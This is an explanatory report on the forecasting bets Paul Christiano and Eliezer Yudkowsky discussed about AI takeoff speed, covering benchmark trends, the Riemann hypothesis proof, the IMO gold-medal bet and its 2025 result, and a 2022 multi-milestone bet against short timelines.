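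Christiano can therefore claim that the lower threshold has been met if planned spending on a project counts, but not if only the cost of a single model does. Nobody has reached the higher threshold on either reading. Christiano also said that low overall growth in AI would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky, because he expected growth to rise to absurd levels quite fast. By that standard, the enormous growth in AI investment since 2021 favours Christiano, though Yudkowsky's theory allowed for it.

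Yudkowsky also said that if ordinary, fairly good programmers were paid $20 million a year, it would be a sign that the world was developing as Christiano expected. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Those offers wouldn't have met the condition, because they went to some of the most sought-after AI researchers in the world.

### Romantic chatbots and self-driving cars

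In the comments on the first conversation, Yudkowsky said his impression was that "waifutech" would earn $1 billion a year before AI drivers were allowed to drive freely on public roads. (A waifu is a fictional character a fan treats as a romantic partner.) This followed from his theory that regulation holds back most uses of AI, since self-driving cars need permission to drive and few laws restricted flirtatious chatbots.

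Yudkowsky admitted that he had not looked into either industry. He said he would not be surprised if romantic chatbots were already earning more than $1 billion a year in China. He also worried that existing self-driving technology might find some less regulated niche and earn $10 billion there. Christiano did not know what "freedom of the road" meant, and proposed asking when driverless taxis or lorries would reach some level of yearly revenue, but they never picked the level. Yudkowsky said they were still only drawing images of the future, which he thought was a lot better than having none.

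The market-research company Appfigures estimated in 2025 that AI companion apps would take in more than $120 million through app stores that year. The estimate excludes subscriptions sold on websites and spending by people who use a general chatbot as a romantic partner. Waymo, Google's sister company, carried passengers on more than 14 million driverless trips in 2025, which would amount to nearly $300 million in fares at about $20 a ride.

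On these rough figures, driverless taxis had more revenue than chatbots, but neither had reached $1 billion. Driverless cars were also still confined to certain cities. A win for the chatbots would have only weakly supported Yudkowsky's view of regulation, because cars are also much harder to build safely. The two men would have learned almost nothing from it about what happens once AI can improve itself.

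### Cotra's basket of benchmarks

Yudkowsky expected surprises but could not say where they would come. He said that in 2015 he couldn't have predicted that the game of Go in particular would break above its trend, so he would have needed to bet on a portfolio of trends.

Cotra proposed that they choose a set of benchmarks, with Yudkowsky betting that more than an agreed number would break upwards within two or three years. In the next transcript, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed how to define a break. Cotra wanted to compare scores with model size rather than with date, so a break would mean that a model ten times larger scored well above the trend from smaller models.

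A basket of benchmarks can provide evidence for or against a vague expectation of surprise. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky gave probabilities, but suppose Christiano gave each of six independent benchmarks a 10% chance of breaking above its trend, and Yudkowsky gave each a 30% chance.

- Christiano would put the chance of two or more breaks at about 11%, and Yudkowsky would put it at 58%. Two or more breaks would therefore favour Yudkowsky by about 5 to 1.
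- Fewer than two breaks would favour Christiano by about 2 to 1.

Christiano said he would bet with anyone who gave him a way to quantify how much was breaking upwards. Yudkowsky hesitated because he expected both of them to fall back on the methods of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. He imagined pointing out that AI was taking less and less time to go from roughly human to superhuman performance, and Christiano looking at the same data and predicting that this would continue. Yudkowsky would protest that this was his trend, but they would have nothing to bet on because their predictions would be the same.

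He also thought measurable trends would usually continue for at least a while, partly because developers aim at the benchmarks. He expected people's sense of a system's intelligence to be harder to fool, but also harder to bet on.

Cotra's main example was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had published earlier in 2021. Their best model solved about 7%. They calculated that if scores kept rising with model size at the same rate, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. In June 2022 Google's Minerva scored 50% with 540 billion parameters, more than 23 powers of ten below that projection.

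Minerva differed from the earlier models in more than size. Google had trained it on a large collection of scientific and mathematical text, and it wrote out its working many times, with the most common result taken as its answer. Cotra had talked about larger models "from the same architecture family", so the two sides would have had to decide whether such methods were allowed. Christiano had said he would adjust for hard problems, on which scores may stay flat for a while and then rise, so his forecast would probably have been higher than the straight line.

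Even so, this jump came nine months after the conversation, on the benchmark Cotra had named, and Yudkowsky would very probably have won that part of the basket. Nobody chose the rest, so there is no way to know who would have won overall. Yudkowsky was reluctant to bet mainly because benchmark trends usually continue, and that reluctance may well have kept him from winning.

### A tenfold saving in machine translation

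On 24 September Christiano said more specifically that he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computing power, and that he expected gains that large to become rarer as a field grew. Yudkowsky said it sounded extremely likely that he would win a bet on that, and asked whether the Transformer would have counted when it appeared in 2017.

Christiano checked the original paper and found that it would have. The Transformer matched earlier systems with about 100 times less computation for English to German translation, and about 10 times less for English to French. He said this surprised him and was evidence against his view. But there were many other data points, and he didn't expect wins that large to continue.

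They then worked out that, to count as a repeat, a new system would have to match the best existing translator while using a tenth of the computing power for training. The comparison had to be with current rivals, since papers often claim large savings over the best system of two years earlier. Christiano said it would be "a significant strike" against him if DeepMind beat Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, by that much within the next year. Yudkowsky became more optimistic that they were getting somewhere, because Christiano had finally named something he did not expect to happen again.

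Yudkowsky made up a test case to find the weak points, in which DeepMind releases a superb translator in 2023 with a graph showing a twelvefold saving. A critic then notices that DeepMind compared it with a year-old rival and that the new system includes an unrelated improvement. Christiano wanted to know how good Google's translator was by then, and whether the new product served a market that was large relative to its research cost.

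A second problem was that the most informative result also seemed to both men the least likely. They would have been more surprised if a system matched the old results with a tenth of the computing power than if it achieved a result the old method couldn't match even with ten times more. Yudkowsky already expected old methods to stop improving at some point. Christiano saw that the bet would be hard to arrange if they agreed that the first outcome was unlikely and the second likely. Companies also had little reason to run either experiment on an expensive model, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would give them the data.

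A real example soon showed how hard the judging would have been. A new program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play, and its average scores were almost three times the previous best for that little practice. When Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed it on 3 and 4 November, Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, straightforwardly falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. Christiano said the ratio of scores was meaningless, and that the right question was how much more practice the older program would need to catch up. One outside estimate was about four times as much.

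Christiano had said a jump of that size would surprise him "in a few years", but this one did not surprise him much. He estimated that learning from limited practice had improved about fourfold in one recent year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain was not shocking. Few people had worked on this test, and it had little economic value. He would have been far more surprised if the same paper had turned out to be crucial to making robots work, because much larger and better-funded teams were trying to do that.

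Christiano's position was consistent, but it meant that the size of a jump alone could never decide the bet. A judge would also have needed to know how many people had been working on the problem and how hard they had tried. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano spent too little time saying which concrete events would or wouldn't fit his view.

Nobody ran the translation test. General-purpose language models have since overtaken specialised translation systems. At the field's main annual contest in 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best systems for most of the language pairs. Such models use far more computing power than a dedicated translation system, so their success doesn't show whether someone could have matched the old systems with a tenth as much. The leading companies have also mostly stopped publishing how much computing power they use. Yudkowsky expected this, and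 it would have left the bet without a result.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from one well-understood set. The positions of these points determine how closely the prime numbers follow their average spacing. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution.

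Yudkowsky suggested betting on a proof by a machine while looking for an early sign of the future he expected. He needed something AI might do before world growth sped up, and which Christiano would not see as part of steady economic progress. A proof looked suitable because it would be spectacular but earn almost no money. He also described a scenario in which it matters anyway, because it persuades Jeff Bezos to invest $50 billion in the next model, and that model ends the world. He found this as plausible as any story about steady economic progress.

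His one reservation was that the problem might be easy for existing techniques, even though they were still far from general intelligence. He liked the example anyway, because he saw a substantial chance of being able to say "SEE!" while there were still a year or two left.

#### The probabilities

Christiano gave a one in three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained growth in gross world product of 7% a year. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90%. That difference would have made an excellent bet. At 90%, Yudkowsky would have given a proof coming first about 2.7 times the probability that Christiano gave it, and Christiano would have given growth without a proof about 6.7 times the probability that Yudkowsky gave it.

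But the exchange published by Christiano and colleagues shows that Christiano had misunderstood where Yudkowsky's confidence came from. Yudkowsky was sure that the growth would not come before the end of the world, but much less sure that the proof would come before it. He put the chance of a proof before the end at 65% if timelines were relatively long, and 40% if the end came within about five years. He reasoned that the faster events moved, the less likely anyone was to get around to this problem or announce a solution.

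With his own figures, the bet was worth much less:

| Yudkowsky's probability | Christiano's probability | What a proof would be worth to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (Christiano's guess) | 33% | 2.7 to 1, about 1.4 bits |
| 65% (longer timelines) | 33% | 1.95 to 1, just under 1 bit |
| 40% (about five years) | 33% | 1.2 to 1, about a quarter of a bit |

Even this comparison is rough, because Christiano's deadline was sustained 7% growth and Yudkowsky's was the end of the world. The difference was small for Yudkowsky, since he didn't expect the growth to come first.

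He was also nervous about the 7% growth rate. The world economy might reach it without AI, and he thought it would be very hard to judge whether growth was "driven by AI". Before betting even at 80%, he wanted a good forecaster to estimate when ordinary growth might reach 7%. Growth in the 2021 rebound came within a percentage point of that rate, although one year would not have counted as sustained.

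Yudkowsky then asked Christiano, in place of a formal bet, to agree at least that a proof before any big AI-driven growth sounded more like Yudkowsky's world than Christiano's. On 24 September Christiano answered that such a proof was "not that surprising". He wasn't sure how early formal mathematics would come among the useful things AI might do, but he guessed somewhere in the middle, or perhaps earlier, because it resembled board games and researchers already had an obvious approach that was working reasonably well. He expected growth of 7% to come fairly late, which left plenty of time for a proof first.

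This removed most of the remaining disagreement they could bet on. If Christiano's considered probability was now closer to one half, a proof would favour Yudkowsky's 65% by only 1.3 to 1. They went on to discuss the size of performance jumps and did not return to this bet.

#### The proof of November 2026

The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, before there had been sustained growth of 7%. Growth was a little over 3% in both 2024 and 2025, so even a boom in 2026 would have meant only one year of such growth.

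It is less clear whether this proof was "automated". Christiano used that word and Yudkowsky wrote "machine-proven", but neither defined his term. In the strictest sense, a program must prove the statement without a mathematician's help, so joint work by a mathematician and a model would not count.

In a well-known precedent from 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Mathematicians call that proof computer-assisted, because the two men supplied the strategy and used the computer for routine work. The new proof belongs in the same category if Alpöge supplied the decisive ideas, but it is much closer to what Christiano and Yudkowsky had in mind if Claude did. "Automated" could also mean that a computer had checked every step, which is a separate question, since a computer can check a proof that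 people found.

A judge who kept to the wording would probably rule against Yudkowsky or declare the question too vague to decide. But the two men wanted to know whether AI would reach the highest level of mathematics before it transformed the economy, and it did, so a judge who considered the question's purpose should rule for him. The involvement of a human partner matters little to that ruling, unless the model's contribution was minor.

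Even a clear win for Yudkowsky would be weak evidence about takeoff. The proof came just after the five years in his lower estimate had run out, so his 65% is the fairer figure to use. Set against Christiano's original one in three, it gives Yudkowsky just under one bit of evidence, and Christiano's second thoughts reduce that further. Yudkowsky had also allowed that a machine might prove the hypothesis while still far from general intelligence, so the proof doesn't show that the end he expects is near.

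The events around the proof give some support to both Yudkowsky and Christiano. Christiano had said that he would worry about being in Yudkowsky's world if AI looked very smart but wasn't adding much value. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a world economy that had been growing at its usual rate somewhat fits that description. But before the proof existed, coding tools were already earning billions of dollars and investors had committed hundreds of billions to AI. Much of that investment followed products that people were paying for, as Christiano's account would suggest, whereas in Yudkowsky's story about Bezos the proof brings in the money.

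### A reader's call for predictions about 2026

One reader, commenting on the published version of Yudkowsky and Christiano's first conversation, was disappointed that there was still no bet. The reader asked supporters of both sides for concrete predictions that could be checked by roughly 2026 and that differed most from what the other side believed.

Another reader, who leaned towards Christiano, replied with seven predictions about programming, household robots, self-driving cars, games, chatbots, economic growth and jobs. This reader considered the list conservative and expected at least five to come true. The first reader offered to bet against four of them, but worried that the predictions would become weaker once the two tried to make them precise. The results have been mixed, as three of those four show.

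**Self-driving cars.** The prediction was that between 10% and 70% of car trips in the United States would be autonomous or in self-driving mode. The actual share is far below 10%. Americans make several hundred million car trips a day, and all of Waymo's driverless trips in 2025 come to less than a tenth of one day's total. Counting Tesla's system, which needs a driver to supervise it, would not bring the share up to 10%, because about a million customers had it at the end of 2025, and the country has more than 280 million registered vehicles.

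One prediction was that humanoid robot maids, butlers and companions would be on sale in some form, but would be underwhelming and rare. This came true. The company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid home robot in October 2025, with first deliveries planned for 2026. The first reader had already lost interest in betting against the prediction after realising that a flashy but useless robot might count.

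**Programming.** The prediction was that systems like Codex would do at least half of the programming work that a human would have done in 2019. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. But programming also includes deciding what to build and finding out why code fails, and nobody publishes a count of all this work, so it is unclear whether AI does half of it.

The two readers also tried to make the prediction about growth specific enough to bet on. The second reader proposed that by 2026 some reputable institution would claim that AI had added at least 0.5% to output in the United States or the world. The first reader found a 2019 article that credited AI with $2 trillion of world output in 2018, based on an estimate from the accounting firm PwC. That was more than 2% of world output, so the proposed prediction had already come true.

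The two readers never placed a bet. The second reader was happy to settle for informal credit, with no judge, and asked for the first reader's own forecasts for 2026. Neither said what a supporter of Yudkowsky would have expected for any of the seven items, so even the clear failure on self-driving cars isn't evidence for or against either theory of takeoff.

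## The bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, 2021 to 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and roughly the top twelfth of contestants win gold. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano gave different probabilities that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025. This became the only clear bet to come out of their dispute about takeoff, with a probability from each man, a deadline and a result.

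### Where the two numbers came from

The exchange began in the comments under one of the published conversations between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky suspected that machine theorem-proving was missing some key trick, as Go programs had been before AlphaGo. He said he "would not be surprised at all" by a run of shocking headlines in 2023, followed in 2024 by an AI winning the IMO Grand Challenge, an open challenge to build an AI that wins a gold medal. Christiano answered that a win in 2024 would surprise him about as much as a 1-in-100 event.

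Christiano asked Yudkowsky for a number in return, since someone who says they would not be surprised might still mean only 2%. A reader mentioned that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave about an 8% chance that the challenge would be met by 2025. Yudkowsky replied that he put the probability at least at 16%. He later said that he had seen the Metaculus forecast and doubled it. He hadn't checked past problems or the scores of existing systems.

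Christiano's forecast changed more. He went from 1% for 2024 to 2%, and then to under 4% for the end of 2025. He then reviewed the ten olympiads from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very impressive theorem prover would do on each. Four looked out of reach, four looked tough but possible, and two looked possible. He realized that he had underestimated how often solving four of the six problems was enough for gold, and that developers could try every year until they got an easy olympiad. Within a week, and without any news about AI, he raised his forecast for gold from under 4% to 8%. He kept 4% for an AI that solved the hardest problem.

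Yudkowsky also argued that people can rule out an advance about two years ahead at most. He recalled asking a group of eminent AI researchers for the least impressive thing that definitely could not be done within two years. Only one answered, naming Winograd schemas, sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. AI systems mastered them the year after the two years ran out. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano could really rule out an advance four years ahead. Christiano said that depended on how long and steady a trend he was extending. Four years felt fairly short to him, though he agreed that theorem-proving offered hardly any trend to extend.

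### The terms published in February 2022

Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out both forecasts after OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved two old olympiad problems. He wanted to give them both a last chance to adjust their numbers. The terms were:

- **Gold.** Christiano gave under 8%, and Yudkowsky over 16%, to an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 olympiad being able to win gold at it, within the contest's time limits.
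- **The hardest problem.** Christiano gave under 4% to an AI solving it under the same conditions. Yudkowsky gave no number.
- **Silver or bronze.** These would earn Yudkowsky no credit. Christiano guessed that an AI had about a 20% chance of getting one of them, but said he had hardly thought about it.

The Grand Challenge also required developers to release the AI as open-source software before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle", because a company might have a capable AI but fail the challenge by not releasing it. Christiano didn't care about the requirement either, so they dropped it.

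Christiano and Yudkowsky were betting for credit rather than money. Christiano would have liked Yudkowsky to name a higher probability, because Christiano would then have earned more credit if no AI won gold. He emailed Yudkowsky and, when Yudkowsky did not revise his forecast, treated it as exactly 16%.

Christiano was also uneasy about which of them held the more unusual view. One commenter thought that most people working in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky and put the probability well above 16%. Christiano said he would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky had the more contrarian view and his own probability was closer to 50%. They had looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement of that kind that would be settled before the end of the world.

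### Problems that are hard for people and easy for machines

Each day's problems get harder, so the third and sixth are usually the hardest. Christiano would count number 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics (problems about counting and arranging things). In those cases he would use number 3. He expected machines to find much of geometry easy and to struggle most with combinatorics problems that need an improvised idea. He would rather have chosen after seeing the problems, but thought it better to commit to a procedure.

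Commenters on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* pointed out that the olympiad's organisers choose problems to be hard for teenagers, not for computers. One cited problem 3 from 2005, an inequality that a suitable program could prove in one line. The organisers might also unknowingly set a problem close to a theorem already in mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. The same commenter thought an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest" problem than to win gold.

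Christiano conceded much of this. He put the chance of a three-variable inequality appearing in the hardest slot at 2–3% per contest, or roughly 10% over four contests. If a serious effort then had a 50% chance of solving it, an AI would have about a 5% chance of winning by that route alone, more than his total forecast of 4%. He said it would be fair to count such a win against him, though he would see it as a technicality and a general forecasting mistake rather than an error about AI.

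A former silver medallist who had served on the jury of another elite contest argued that gold was by far the easier target. A program can turn a geometry problem into a system of equations and solve it by calculation, and juries accept problems that can be solved this way if the calculation would take a good contestant more than a few hours. Two geometry problems are worth 14 points, and a program that also solves the easiest combinatorics problem and a moderately difficult one in algebra or number theory has a chance of gold. The commenter thought a specialised program might score 35 points on the 2015 problems without coming close to solving problem 6.

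An AI could win gold by combining several narrow tricks, which would be weak evidence of general intelligence. Christiano accepted that the medal was a noisy measure, which was why he had raised his forecast for gold above his forecast for the hardest problem. He had really wanted to predict that the hardest problems, especially the improvised ones, would be very hard for machines.

### What Christiano expected to learn

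Christiano wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, where "transformative" means changing the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He might also raise his probability of a hard, or fast, takeoff from 30% to 50%. A gold would suggest to him that takeoff depended more on social facts and engineering effort than on slow, smooth improvement as models grow. It would also support Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, and suggest that Christiano's forecasts were too narrow.

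Going from 30% to 50% multiplies the odds of a hard takeoff by about 2.3, so he must have thought a gold was about 2.3 times as likely if takeoff was going to be hard. Since he gave gold an 8% chance overall, that works out to about 13% if takeoff was going to be hard and a little under 6% if it wasn't. By the same arithmetic, four olympiads without a gold should have lowered his 30% only to about 28%.

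Christiano also listed what the result would barely bear on:

- deep facts about intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems
- whether extending trends is a good way to forecast, since there was almost no trend to extend
- whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had invested in theorem-proving
- whether investors will pour money into economically important uses of AI before takeoff, since theorem-proving has little economic impact

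He called the bet mostly "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. That is hard to reconcile with a 20-point rise in his probability of a hard takeoff, because he said the result would hardly test smooth progress in crowded fields or heavy early investment, two of his main reasons for expecting a slow takeoff. The rise makes more sense if he lost confidence in his own judgement, but then any similarly large surprise about AI should have changed his probability about as much.

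### How many bets it would take

The evidence from a bet depends on the probability each person gave to what happened. If the first person gave it p and the second gave it q, the result is log₂(p/q) bits of evidence for the first person's view over the second's.

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. An observer who had trusted both men equally would now favour him by 2 to 1.
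- If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits. The observer would favour him by only about 1.1 to 1.

If 16% was the right probability, Yudkowsky would gain one bit 16% of the time and lose 0.13 bits the other 84%, an average gain of about 0.05 bits. Moving the observer from even odds to 10 to 1 in his favor takes log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, so he would need about 67 independent bets of this kind. Christiano would still have about a one in seven chance of being ahead by luck after that many bets. If 8% was right instead, Christiano would need about 82 bets to reach 10 to 1.

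The bets are this weak because both men thought the event unlikely. In the November comments, Christiano had imagined eight bets on events to which he gave 4% and Yudkowsky gave 12%. If none of the eight events happened, Christiano would gain a factor of two. A reader suggested finding something to which Yudkowsky gave well over 50%. Yudkowsky expected it to be very difficult to find anything that he thought 75% likely within five years and Christiano thought 25% likely. The table shows the kind of bet they lacked.

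| Yudkowsky's probability | Christiano's probability | Yudkowsky's gain if it happens | Christiano's gain if it doesn't | Bets needed for 10 to 1, if Yudkowsky's figure is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 8% | 1 bit | 0.13 bits | about 67 |
| 12% | 4% | 1.58 bits | 0.13 bits | about 42 |
| 75% | 25% | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | about 4 |

The lopsided gains in the first two rows fit Yudkowsky's description of the whole dispute. On 26 November 2021, he and Christiano returned to EfficientZero, an Atari-playing program whose apparent leap had first seemed to Yudkowsky to refute Christiano. The improvement now looked much smaller than he had believed, and DeepMind had published similar results right after it. "You win a Bayes point," he told Christiano, according to the transcript by Christiano and Yudkowsky. But he added that if progress is jerky, Christiano should expect small wins in most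 weeks and Yudkowsky a larger one every year or two. Both therefore wanted to judge many such results together, and the olympiad bet supplied only one.

Christiano had first written that an observer who gave the two of them equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold. One reader thought this far too strong and would have moved only to about 1.05 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor after a gold, and to 1.005 to 1 in Christiano's favor without one. At 1.05 to 1 per win, Yudkowsky would need 48 wins in a row to reach 10 to 1. The reader would also have updated more on a gold in 2022 than on one in 2025.

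Christiano agreed that his suggestion was unreasonable as advice and moved it to a footnote. He gave two reasons for a smaller update. Observers already had other evidence about both men that overlapped with the evidence from the bet. The bet also compared a few hours of Christiano's thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, but people wanted to know whose theory of AI was right. Yudkowsky's forecast was also hardly distinctive if many deep-learning researchers would have given a higher probability without sharing his views on takeoff.

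### Silver in 2024, and an argument about wording

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of that year's six problems. They scored 28 points, a silver-medal result and one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into the formal language Lean, and some solutions took up to three days. For problem 6, the system found the answer itself by generating hundreds of candidates and narrowing them down before it proved the right one. One reader had objected that the Lean version of the problem contained the answer, which contestants had to find for themselves.

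The result met neither the bet's medal requirement nor its time limit. But it made a gold medal in 2025 look much more likely, and people began to care about exactly what Christiano and Yudkowsky had agreed to.

Much of the argument took place on a play-money prediction market on Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which a reader had set up in 2022. The market would pay out if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Yudkowsky had originally spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had written about an AI built before the olympiad it was attempting. A model built in the autumn of 2025 could therefore meet Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's, and it might have seen the olympiad's solutions during training.

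Traders on the Manifold market disagreed about whether a new OpenAI model could win the bet by doing well on the 2024 problems. Christiano told them that at that point he would judge only on the 2025 olympiad. When one trader asked Yudkowsky how likely he was to rule on unclear cases, Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano would probably work out how the bet had settled.

Before the 2025 results came out, Christiano posted a long list of conditions. The main ones were:

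- The developers had to have built the AI, and chosen its settings, before 15 July 2025.
- It had four and a half hours for each day's problems.
- It could write proofs in ordinary language or in a formal one, but had to submit a single proof for each problem. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best.
- Only complete solutions counted, with no partial credit.
- A company could grade its own AI's work, as long as its conclusion looked defensible.

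Christiano said he would have given about 10%, rather than 8%, if companies had until the end of 2025 to attempt that year's problems. He would not think it crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory on a late attempt, but said "we just weren't predicting the same event". Although the bet had numbers and a date, the two had gone more than three years without agreeing on one description of what would decide it.

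### Gold in July 2025

On Saturday 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 points by solving the first five problems. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former olympiad medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. Google DeepMind announced the result of an advanced version of its Gemini model on Monday 21 July. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that it solved the same five problems as OpenAI's model and got the same score.

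The threshold for gold was 35 points, the value of five complete solutions, so neither system needed partial credit. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs, which came within the time limit. OpenAI had not taken part in the official grading. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that small changes to the format can turn a student who might miss bronze into a reliable gold medallist, and he declined to comment on results whose developers had not disclosed their methods in advance. But Christiano's terms allowed companies to grade themselves and required only one system to qualify. He confirmed that an AI had succeeded, and Manifold's market paid out.

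Under the 2022 calculation, Yudkowsky had won one bit. The result was still uncertain in July 2025, when the market's price fell to 45% from above 80% earlier in the year. It jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement.

Christiano had already explained on the Manifold market why his forecast might have been too low. As a former contestant, he thought he had overestimated how hard a task in his own field would be for a machine. Yudkowsky had also picked the claim he disagreed with most, making it more likely to be one of Christiano's mistakes. Christiano had also felt some pull to stay consistent with his low initial forecast. But he did not think these were the main reasons. Public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

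He had mainly worried about a more traditional theorem prover narrowly winning gold in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. Instead, language models writing in prose won gold in a year when it required 35 points. OpenAI said that its model had not been built specially for the olympiad. If that is right, the commenters' worry about a collection of narrow tricks doesn't apply to OpenAI's result.

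Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal nevertheless revealed little new ability. On a difficulty scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal", the coach of the US team rated the five problems that the models solved between 5 and 25. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had so many problems rated 25 or lower. Google had already announced in May that one of its models had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI considered reliability the real advance, because each system got five long proofs right in a single submission.

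This supports the reader who wanted a much smaller update. If the olympiad had included two hard problems, as it usually does, the same models might have missed gold, and Christiano would have gained his 0.13 bits even though AI was just as capable. But harder problems in 2025 would not have made his 8% a good forecast, because any of four contests could have proved him wrong, and he had warned that an AI would eventually meet an easy one.

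### The hardest problem

Christiano's other forecast was correct. The sixth problem in 2025 was combinatorics, so it was the hardest under his rule, and one of only three since 2000 rated 50. According to Epoch AI, no language model found the right answer, let alone a proof.

The rule had mattered in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed. Because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, the exception Christiano wrote in 2021 made problem 3 count as the hardest. Problem 3 was also the harder of the two for AlphaProof, which failed to solve it. Even if problem 6 had counted, AlphaProof's three-day running time would have ruled out a win.

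Yudkowsky had never given a probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano's success earned him no credit against Yudkowsky. Christiano could have earned some from a side bet he suggested in November 2021. He thought that if an AI won gold, there was only about a 20% chance that it would solve all six problems, and he guessed that Yudkowsky might say 50%, because Yudkowsky expected AI to jump past human level. If Yudkowsky had accepted that number, the 2025 result of five out of six problems would have given Christiano log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits, cancelling two-thirds of what he lost on the gold.

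AI systems first solved the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, one contest too late to count for the bet. RedNote's model got a perfect score, as reported by Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, and so did a system from Huawei, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). The best AI scores in 2024, 2025 and 2026 were 28, 35 and 42. Different companies built the systems and the problems varied in difficulty, but one more solved problem each year looks more like the gradual progress Christiano expected than a sudden jump, though it came sooner than he predicted.

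## The 2022 bet against short timelines, built from benchmarks

The olympiad bet depended on a single event, so one easy exam could decide it. In April 2022, two months after Christiano published the terms of that bet, two forecasters of AI progress offered a bet on seven events, including an olympiad gold medal.

They were answering a 2022 LessWrong post, *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk.) The post drew on a week of new papers, including one on Google's language model PaLM. It gave a greater than 30% chance that this was already "the crunch-time section of a short-timelines world", in which AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years, between 2025 and 2029.

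In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu called this claim "strongly overstated" and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) They feared the post would push the movement's leaders to act hastily. The next day the post's author withdrew the call for an alarm but stood by the probability of roughly human-level AI.

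### The terms

Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven milestones:

| Milestone | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | An average above 80% in every subject |
| MATH, problems from school competitions | A score above 90% without a calculator or the ability to run code |
| APPS, programming problems | More than 80% of the competition-level problems solved at the first attempt, passing every test |
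| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal under Christiano's criteria |
| Training run | A single model trained with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion to rent |
| Household robot | Loading and unloading an ordinary dishwasher and putting the dishes away, with errors in under 1% of tests and in less than 120% of a person's time |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, counting mistakes that a human driver prevented |

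Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one of these happened by the deadline. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, or 3 to 1 in their favour for 1 January 2030. LessWrong user Tomás B. took the 2026 version at $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version and staked $1,500 against their $500.

Under the bet's rules, a benchmark score wouldn't count if test questions were in the model's training data. A robot video had to show at least ten dishes and include the system's failure rate. If the two sides disagreed about whether a robot met the conditions, they would email the first author of the paper or video to ask.

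### Why seven milestones

No single benchmark measures general ability, because developers can train a system for one test, and a test may turn out to be easier than it looked. The bet let Barnett and Besiroglu win even if AI reached one milestone, which protected them against one such case. Barnett argued that all seven tasks would be trivial for AGI and very easy for an AI only a few steps short of it.

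He also thought benchmarks were "fairly neutral markers between takeoff views". A bet on economic growth would have put off people who, like Yudkowsky, expected little growth before the end of the world. Barnett assumed that even they expected AI to do well on benchmarks first.

But a bundle also gives the other side more ways to win, since any of 21 pairs of milestones would be enough. If the seven milestones were independent and each had a 20% chance, two or more would happen 42% of the time. If each had about a 23% chance, the 2026 bet would have been fair.

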